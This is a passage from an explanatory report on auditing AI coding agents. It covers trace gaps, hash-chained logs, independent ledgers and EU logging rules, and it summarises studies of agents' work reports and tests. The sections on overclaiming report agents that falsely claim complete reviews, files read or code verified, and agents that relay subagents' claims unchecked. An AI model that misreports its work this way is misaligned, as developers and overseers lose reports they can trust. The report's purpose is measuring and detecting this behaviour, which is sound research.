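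Work also passes between separate sessions, where no such link exists. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read a file that the other had written. The typical gap between writing and reading was 8.8 days. When they looked only for sessions that started within ten minutes of another's end, they found six of the 24 pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities for AI safety, makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records connected.

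Long runs create another gap because the harness condenses long conversations into summaries. A summary may omit the employee's instruction to leave the invoicing code alone, so the model no longer has it when it acts, even though it remains in the full transcript. An auditor who reads only the transcript would conclude that the agent ignored the instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the harness log which constraints and identifiers each summary kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript.

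The model's reasoning is often missing too. Some companies return only a summary, and others hide it. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the events that Codex exports to monitoring systems. These events record reasoning only as a count of tokens, the units of text a model generates, and include an excerpt of tool output. Full reasoning would help an auditor understand why the agent chose an approach. But it would still be the agent's own account, so the auditor would need another layer to confirm any fact in it.

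### When "tests pass" describes another version

Suppose the payment run had ended differently, with the following six events.

| Event | Time | What happened | Code version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | The employee asked for an import that is safe to run twice | Original |
| 2 | 14:09 | The agent edited the import and added a test | A |
| 3 | 14:11 | The agent ran all 42 tests, and they passed | A |
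| 4 | 14:13 | The agent edited the import again to shorten the lookup | B |
| 5 | 14:14 | The agent opened a pull request | B |
| 6 | 14:15 | The agent reported that all 42 tests pass | |

Every entry in this trace is accurate, but the 42 tests passed on version A, and the company received version B. The agent shortened the lookup after the tests ran, so the results don't show whether that change broke it.

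An auditor can catch this by checking whether the last passing test run came after the last edit. Here it came two minutes before. This check fails if something outside the trace changed the code, such as a colleague or a program that reformats files on saving. It is safer to compute a fingerprint of the files when the tests run and compare it with a fingerprint of the files in the pull request. A build server can provide the same assurance by rerunning the tests on the commit itself.

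Khan and K S, who work at Intel, measured how often agents stop without running a check after their last edit. They used every transcript of GitHub Copilot's agent mode on Khan's workstation from April 23 to October 5, 2026. The 45 sessions contained 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions, all from real work. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and 893 of these episodes changed code.

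They then wrote rules to find any check after the last successful code edit. Running a test suite, compiling the program, running the changed script or opening the page in a browser all counted as checks. Under the final version of the rules, 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1 percent) had no check after the last edit.

To measure the errors in these labels, Khan inspected 30 random episodes of each kind. Of those labelled unverified, 25 really were, and of those labelled verified, one was not. The corrected estimate combines the two rates:

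0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234.

About 23.4 percent of the code-changing episodes ended unverified (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7 percent). The agents' to-do lists were even less reliable. Of 322 items that an agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8 percent) had no check between the edit and the completion mark.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the rules gave an unverified share of 42.1 percent because it missed many of the informal ways agents try out their work. Under the final rules, formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of the checks found, and running the changed program made up 40.3 percent.

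The figure has errors in both directions. The rules detect that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent that ran a failing test and stopped counts as having verified its work. The transcripts also leave out checks that the developer made by hand. All the sessions come from one developer and one product, and Khan both helped design the rules and judged the samples. The study is good evidence that the problem is common in at least one person's ordinary work, but the rate could be different elsewhere. An unverified episode may also have produced good code.

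### Why a line of code looks the way it does

A month later, the accountant may ask about a single line of code. Version control can show which commit last changed it, but not the problem that led to the change. In the original payment run, the agent introduced the fault in an edit it made after its new test failed on three payments without a reference. A reviewer who knew this would have a reason to ask how the code treats such payments.

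*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps this history. The agent writes a program, generates tests, runs them and repairs the code for up to six rounds. Each time a repair changes a snippet, a database links that snippet to the failing test, the round, the error message and the model's explanation. In one illustrative example, a program that converts numbers to Roman numerals returns IIII instead of IV, and the lines the agent then changes are linked to the test for the number 4. A viewer colours each line by how often it has changed and shows the line's history when the user points at it.

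On 30 small programming tasks with one pair of models, 30 percent of the snippets had a history that recorded a reason for them beyond the original request. On 20 completed tasks with another model, the share was 20.7 percent. The remaining snippets had no such record, and they would include any code based on a mistaken assumption that the agent made at the start and never tested.

The links also need careful reading. TraceCoder attaches a failure to every snippet that changed in the repair, even if only one change fixed it. Some of the generated tests had the wrong expected answer, so the record can correctly show why a line changed even when the reason was bad. All the tasks were single-file Python programs, and Alssadi and colleagues did not test whether the history helps people find faults.

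### What a hash chain can reveal

An accurate trace is of little use if someone can rewrite it before the audit. A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a different input with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i).

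*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and starts from a fixed value. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes in order and looks for the first one that does not match.

The steps are easier to follow with a toy function. Each of the six events above gets an arbitrary code number, the chain starts with h(0) = 100, and H(a, b) is the last three digits of 7a + b. The first event's number is 412, so h(1) is the last three digits of 700 + 412 = 1112, which are 112. A function this simple would make the record easy to forge, but the chain works the same way with a secure one.

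| Event | Code number | Original chain | Forged chain | Chain without event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 412 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 2. Edit to version A | 95 | 879 | 879 | 879 |
| 3. Tests pass | 730 | 883 | 883 | 883 |
| 4. Edit to version B | 268 (forged: 305) | 449 | 486 | |
| 5. Pull request | 581 | 724 | 983 | 762 |
| 6. Work report | 347 | 415 | 228 | 681 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the late edit by replacing event 4 with an entry in which the agent only reads the file. The new entry has the number 305. If the forger changes nothing else, the auditor computes 486 where the log has 449 and detects the forgery.

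A forger who can write to the whole log will also replace the later hashes. The forged chain then ends in 228, and every step in it is correct. The auditor can detect the change only with an original hash from event 4 or later, such as the final value of 415, stored where the forger cannot reach it. The hash of event 3 would not help, because it is 883 in both chains.

Someone could also delete the last entry. The first five entries would still form a valid chain, so the auditor needs to know how many entries there should be or what the final hash was. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in the system's log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and could therefore shorten or rewrite the log without detection. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with another party.

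A stored hash cannot reveal that event 4 is missing if the harness never recorded it. The chain then runs from 883 to 762 to 681, and the copy kept elsewhere is also 681. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove the general point by comparing a history in which the agent took only the recorded actions with one in which it also took a forbidden action that nobody recorded. Both leave the same log, with the same valid hashes, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, accordingly lists completeness as a non-goal.

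Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can pass verification even when the record of a run is wrong. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness leave out a model reply in 14 runs and insert a made-up sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Code fingerprints can sometimes reveal an edit missing from the trace when the hash chain cannot. If the trace shows that the tests ran on version A and contains no later edit, but the code server's record shows that it received version B, someone must have edited the code in between. This works because the code server's record does not come from the harness.

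### A second record outside the harness

Dai and colleagues generalised this idea by having a separate program log every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file that changes during a run. Fixed rules then compare this log with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the separate log is something the harness left out, and an entry found only in the harness's record may be made up.

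They fixed the rules in advance, then tested the method on 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 copies of the records in which they had altered one entry. It raised no false alarms for invented or rewritten material on the 84 original records, though it did find SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of them. It also detected 109 of 115 altered records from runs with another model.

The researchers also tried a harness that changed the output of a failing test to a passing one before it reached the model, so the ledger's copy of the conversation contained the false result too. But the ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, which still indicated failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

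The method does not check the prompts that the harness writes, and it can miss a change to the last tool output of a run, because that output never goes back to the model. An operator who controls both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger, but an auditor can make that check only with access to such copies. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet shown how well the comparison works on runs of many hours.

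Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept logs that only the framework wrote. Companies can get part of the benefit of an independent record from systems they already have, because a code server or build server writes its records separately from the agent.

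The claim determines how much of a second record an auditor needs. One reliable entry can disprove the claim that the agent never touched the invoicing code, but confirming it requires a log that would have captured every write to the invoicing folder. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for a company that says a person approves every external email. A single unapproved email disproves this, provided the log of approvals is complete, but proving it requires a complete account of the emails.

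### Who reads the traces

Traces grow much faster than people can read them. Reading the 102,233 records from Khan's workstation once, at five seconds each, would take 142 hours, or about three and a half working weeks. In practice, people look at a trace when something has gone wrong, or when they return to a session and want to know what the agent has done. The 45 sessions contained 195 returns after more than 30 minutes without activity, typically after two and a half hours.

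*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a company can divide the review of an agent's records between an AI agent and people. Codex sends central monitoring systems data on user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of outside tool servers, and network requests that the sandbox allowed or blocked. Ordinary security software can report that a program started or a file changed, but it gives little indication of what the user wanted. When such software raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent examines the original request and the surrounding events. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs a response.

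OpenAI gives no error rates for the triage agent. The arrangement also depends on an alert, so a fault that involves no suspicious action, like the one in the payment import, would probably never reach the security team. *OpenTelemetry events*, a change to Codex's documentation by vishnu-oai, describes the telemetry export as disabled by default, so other companies have to turn it on. Even then, Codex leaves out the text of user prompts unless the company changes another setting. Without that text, an auditor can see what the agent did but not what the user asked for.

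AI models are quite good at explaining failures from the record of a run. Dai and colleagues gave records of coding runs to three models, which identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91 percent of the runs. When given only the finished code, none of the models identified the fault in more than 17 percent. The models were much worse at judging whether a record was genuine. To test this, the researchers altered one entry in each of 115 records and asked the models and a panel of people whether the records had been changed.

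| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

These rates would cause trouble in practice, where few records are likely to be false. If ten records in 1,000 were altered, a reader with Claude Sonnet 5's rates would flag about five of them, along with about 50 genuine ones. All three models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

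Newer models may well read traces better. But even a perfect reader can't find an omission that leaves no mark in the record, and neither can a detector that compares an agent's report with its trace. Dai and colleagues' outside ledger succeeded because it supplied the missing evidence and used fixed rules for the comparison.

Storing the record of a run is easy compared with reading it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures of about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for a hash-chained log, or roughly half a megabyte for a run with 1,000 events. Khan and K S condensed more than five months of transcripts into a 15-megabyte ledger, a fifth of the original size, and verified its whole hash chain in a third of a second. However, they built the ledger from Copilot's transcripts, so it lacks any action the transcripts did not record.

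Privacy is a more serious problem. Khan and K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Agents had repeated some of these in their messages and passed them to commands. Anyone who can read such traces may be able to use the keys. Their ledger avoids this by storing no message, command or file content. An auditor can use it to check the order of edits and tests, but not to find out what the employee asked for or what a test printed.

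### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for one group of biometric systems, and it does not specify which records would answer a particular question about an agent.

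The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

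Writing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk, so the company with the payment import would probably have no duty under Article 12 to keep the agent's trace. If an agent helped build a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, Article 12 would require that system to log its own operation but would not require a record of how the agent wrote the code.

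## Can the agent's report of its own work be trusted?

People approve few of an agent's actions and rarely read a whole trace, so most of them learn what it did from its work report. Developers use the report to decide what to inspect, and where nobody reads the code, it may be their only reason for accepting the work. Other agents rely on it too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming a long job in a new session starts from the records of earlier sessions. A false statement that the user overlooks can therefore mislead the agent in every later session.

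A false report and failed work are separate faults. If the agent had left the payment import half finished but truthfully reported that payments without a reference still produce duplicates, the employee would know what remained to be done. A false report about correct code is hard to expose, because tests that the agent only claimed to have run would pass if someone ran them later.

A statement is an overclaim if the trace contradicts it, for example if the agent says it read a file it never opened. This definition requires no judgement about the agent's intentions or the quality of its code.

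### Incomplete reviews presented as complete

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents overclaim. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off and a backup job that reports success when it fails.

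| Job | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

All five jobs were feasible. Each set of files fitted into the context window of every proprietary model, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The agent was prompted to explain how it had scoped its review, with no pressure to exaggerate. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

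A program measured coverage by searching the tool results in each trace for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough to count the file as touched, even if a subagent had read the file. This rule is lenient, since 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

Only 366 runs (32.1 percent) touched every file. For the other 774, a judging model compared the agent's final message and brief with the list of untouched files. It found that 152 reports disclosed that the review was incomplete, 213 didn't mention it, and 409 falsely claimed that the review was complete. Smyth and colleagues count the last two groups as misleading, and together they make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs. When the judging model repeated its assessment eight times, it reached the same verdict every time on 91 percent of the runs. Most of the differences were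 over whether a misleading report was an omission or a false claim.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Omitted the gap | Falsely claimed completeness | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
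| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

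Some agents claimed to have read files they never opened. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proof files but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had opened only 175, and the defect it missed was in one of the 46 it hadn't opened.

Omissions are harder to spot because every sentence in the report can be true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of the files, since a program can compile a file without the model reading it. Agents can also disclose such gaps. In another run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its findings.

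### What a claim of completeness is worth

A user who receives a claim of completeness wants to know how likely it is to be true. Smyth and colleagues did not count how many of the 366 complete runs made such a claim. If all of them did, there were 366 true claims and 409 false ones, and the share of true claims was

366 / (366 + 409) = 0.47.

The share in these runs was at most 47 percent, and it was lower if some complete runs made no such claim.

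Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. The difference came from what the agents had read, not from the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to detect. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

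Requiring the agent to use subagents makes a claim of completeness more reliable. Smyth and colleagues tested six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. They told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and to do everything itself in the other half. With subagents, the agent touched every file in 405 of 600 runs, compared with 258 of 600 without them. The share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9 to 69.6 percent, and false claims of completeness fell from 207 to 98. On the same assumption as before, a claim of completeness would be true in 81 percent of cases with subagents and 55 percent without.

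However, the remaining gaps became harder to learn about. Among incomplete reviews by the Claude models, the share that were misleading rose from 65 percent without subagents to 88 percent with them. For each GPT model, the share was above 90 percent with or without subagents. Part of the rise may be because subagents finished many reviews that a single agent would have left incomplete, which changed the mix of incomplete reviews being compared.

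These rates do not apply to ordinary coding. Smyth and colleagues chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The same model can also score far better on another measure. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of Anthropic's technical documentation, reports a 4.6 percent rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

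### False statements in everyday sessions

The best estimate for ordinary work comes from Yang and colleagues, who found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24 percent), and three or more in 57. They kept these reports from a random sample of coding sessions in SWE-chat, a collection that developers had agreed to make public. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the trace, and another verified the result.

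"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it also covers claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers separately analysed 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. A few belong to more than one category.

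| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its change to a different branch from the one the pull request uses |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending tasks when the folder lists ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blames one audio component for a silent recording without having tested it separately |
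| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports that a fix is in a pull request that had closed over an hour before the fix existed |

In one case of overstated success, a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that the routine discarded every command in the setup file, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had not checked that its edit created any tables.

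Correcting such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent and tool time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, although the broken software may explain some of that.

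In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58 percent of these, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported the state of its work. In one episode, a developer asked the agent to verify that a feature was finished and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer got a database error when trying the feature.

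This count leaves out false reports that the developer believed, or noticed and fixed without comment. A false claim to have read a file would rarely be counted, because nothing breaks straight away.

Episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while false reports made up a growing share of them. This does not mean that false reports became more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either. False reports make up 26.66 percent of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36 percent in editors. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which could account for part of the trend.

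### Reports on code that never ran

In the altered payment run, the agent tested version A of the import and delivered version B. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found the same problem in real runs. They asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared 61 final reports with the traces, the delivered code and the feedback the agents had received. Nine reports conflicted with these records, six of them about programs built from scratch. In four of those six, the agent claimed that its code worked, although the code had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its final program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

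Other reports contradicted feedback that the agent had already received. In one, Qwen3.6 described a web research tool as complete and validated, with all its citations resolving, even though the grader had reported one round earlier that it found no matching citations.

The programs built from scratch averaged 11.2 points out of 100 on held-out cases, yet the records contradicted only six of the 42 reports about them. One reason is that 19 of the reports acknowledged partial completion or failure. The researchers also counted a report as false only when the records contradicted its claims, so a program's later failure on held-out cases was not enough. This standard was stricter than that of Yang and colleagues, which helps to explain the lower rate.

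The nine reports that the records contradicted were all claims of completion, and none were among the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A user can therefore trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success, although 21 reports are too few to rule out an error rate above ten percent for admissions.

### Why agents overstate their work

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion. If the grader that scores a model's attempts relies mainly on the final message, a confident claim of a full review may score higher than an honest account of the gaps. A model could also develop a habit of claiming completion under an accurate grader if the training tasks were so short that it always finished them. Training would then never penalize the claim, and the habit would produce false reports only on longer jobs.

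The researchers did not test either version, and the supporting evidence is indirect. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the output of software tools, which learned to insert assurances of success. The assurances raised the scores it received from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate.

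OpenAI responded to o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so the fix evidently didn't carry over to long reviews. This result is consistent with the training explanation but doesn't prove it.

Another possible cause is that the agent no longer has the relevant facts when it writes its report, but *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this is not the main one. The agents in the study usually had the information but did not put it in their reports. The researchers wrote 4,799 questions about failures, decisions and remaining risks in 37 coding tasks. Agents scored 93.6 percent when they answered from a saved copy of their own session. A model that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0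 percent, and the same model scored 92.7 percent with the full record.

In one task, the agent had worked out that its change could cause a server error for some users after they changed their password, but its progress reports did not explain when this would happen. A supervisor does not need every such detail, but the gap between the reports and the full record was about 36 points even for questions that two AI models both judged relevant to a supervisor. Asking the agent specific questions can recover much of the missing information, if the person knows what to ask.

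The evidence from real sessions is less clear. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.3 percent of all episodes to lost context but could not determine the cause of nearly half of the false reports. Lost context may matter more in very long runs, where the harness condenses the conversation.

An agent may also repeat a subagent's false claim. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as Smyth and colleagues note. Relayed claims cannot be the main cause of the false reports in OverclaimBench, because agents made 207 false claims of completeness in the 600 runs where they had no subagents and 98 in the 600 runs where they did. Some of those 98 may have come from subagents, but the researchers did not trace how many.

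None of these explanations quite fits a false claim about a file the agent did read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the step correctly without mentioning the change and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the standard version instead of the one in the file.

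### What a detector can settle

Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the trace. It receives the complete report and the part of the trace that precedes it, but none of the user's later complaints. It works in three steps:

1. It picks out each claim in the report that someone could check.
2. It looks for relevant evidence in the trace, guided by the four categories of error. For a claim of success, for instance, it checks whether the work covers everything the agent claims.
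3. It labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, quotes the evidence and gives its reasons.

The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled. It flagged 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they gave the same model only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, those figures fell to 60 and 79 percent. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 others. A reviewer could therefore check roughly 460 flagged claims, each with its evidence attached, instead of all 2,356.

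A detector works best on claims about actions and results that the trace records. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button, instead of as the user scrolled down. FaithDetector flagged the mismatch. It can also check whether the tests ran after the last edit, or which branch received a change. However, if the harness omits some actions from the trace, an action's absence does not prove that the agent's claim was false.

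Whether a claim counts as supported sometimes depends on how much a checker may infer. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The trace showed that the file did not exist beforehand and the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged it because there was no direct confirmation, which counted as a false alarm.

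A better detector does not help when the trace contains no evidence for or against a claim. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but for 56 of them they could not establish from the records exactly what was wrong. They also excluded unresolved claims from the test of FaithDetector, so its accuracy figures apply only to claims that could be settled from the available records. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which specifies what a session log should contain, likewise distinguishes what happened in a session from its outcome.

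One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on the live server. The health check had passed, but for an older version, and the new one had not yet started. A person could tell this from the trace because the health check result included the version. Otherwise, someone would have had to inspect the server itself. A person cannot tell from the trace whether an agent examined a proof carefully, only that the text reached the model.

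A reviewer therefore needs a third verdict, "not established", for claims that the trace neither supports nor contradicts. Yang and colleagues propose that agents expose these gaps by stating which version they checked, under what conditions, what the evidence is and what remains unverified. They warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then score well by omitting real achievements. Nobody has yet tested whether such reports help people make better decisions.

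Even a perfect detector would have passed the original payment report, because the trace supports both statements in the report. The detector would have missed the lost payments because none of the 42 tests covered them.

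## Do the tests an agent writes catch its own mistakes?

In the payment run, the agent's only new test exposed one fault but passed after the next edit introduced another. An agent's own test can miss a fault in two ways. It can be wrong, requiring behaviour the user did not ask for, or it can be right but too weak, with no case where the faulty code gives a wrong answer. The payment test was too weak because no two payments in its sample file were identical.

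A wrong test is harder to notice because it can agree with wrong code. Suppose the employee asks for a fee of five euros on invoices more than 30 days late, and the agent takes this to include invoices that are exactly 30 days late. It writes a function and a test in Python:

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    return 5 if days_late >= 30 else 0

def test_late_fee():
    assert late_fee(29) == 0
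    assert late_fee(30) == 5
```

The function uses `>=` ("at least") where it should use `>` ("more than"). Each line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. Both assertions hold, so the test passes, and customers who are exactly 30 days late pay a fee they do not owe. If a colleague later corrected the function, the test would fail, which would make the correction look like a mistake.

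Running single assertions on both versions of the function gives four possible outcomes.

| Assertion | Faulty function | Correct function | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `late_fee(60) == 5` | Passes | Passes | Too weak to expose the fault |
| `late_fee(30) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Repeats the fault |
| `late_fee(30) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Catches the fault |
| `late_fee(31) == 0` | Fails | Fails | Raises a false alarm |

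While working, an agent has only the test results for its own function. It cannot tell from a pass alone whether the assertion is sound, or from a failure alone whether the code or the assertion is at fault.

### How often agents write tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects, with held-out tests that decide whether an agent has solved each one. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses 5,000 runs on these problems, all using mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves the rest to the model. Six models worked with that prompt across 3,000 of the runs.

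| Model | Runs with a new test file | Problems solved | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Not analysed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only 12 of its 500 runs and still solved more problems than three models that nearly always wrote them. The other five models' test files contained 44,196 print statements and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. A print statement might show that the fee for 30 days is 5, and the agent then decides whether that is right. Printing values helps an agent understand unfamiliar code, but it doesn't record an expected value that a program could check again later or a reviewer could dispute.

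For the other 2,000 runs, the researchers changed the instructions to tell two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. They then compared each run with the same model's earlier run on the same problem.

| Model | New instruction | Runs that switched as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 466 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
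| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 184 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 340 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 373 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The number of solved problems changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it newly solved 27 problems and no longer solved 27 others.

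This does not show that testing is useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6.4 percentage points fewer solved problems to 1.2 more, so the data are compatible with a loss of as many as 32 problems. An agent that wrote no test file could still run the project's existing tests or try out its change with a single command. The researchers ran each problem once under each prompt, and the models date from late 2025. They measured whether writing tests helps an agent reach a correct result, not whether those tests would expose an incorrect one.

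Some newer models also keep testing long after their tests pass, usually without changing the code. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models and scored the code at intermediate points. After its first passing test run, Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands, mostly for further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In mini-SWE-agent, it submitted the same code it had at that first pass in 80 to 87 percent of these runs. Later changes were more common in another harness, SWE-agent, where stopping early would have lowered the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke correct code more often than they repaired faulty code.

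### Valid tests that miss faults

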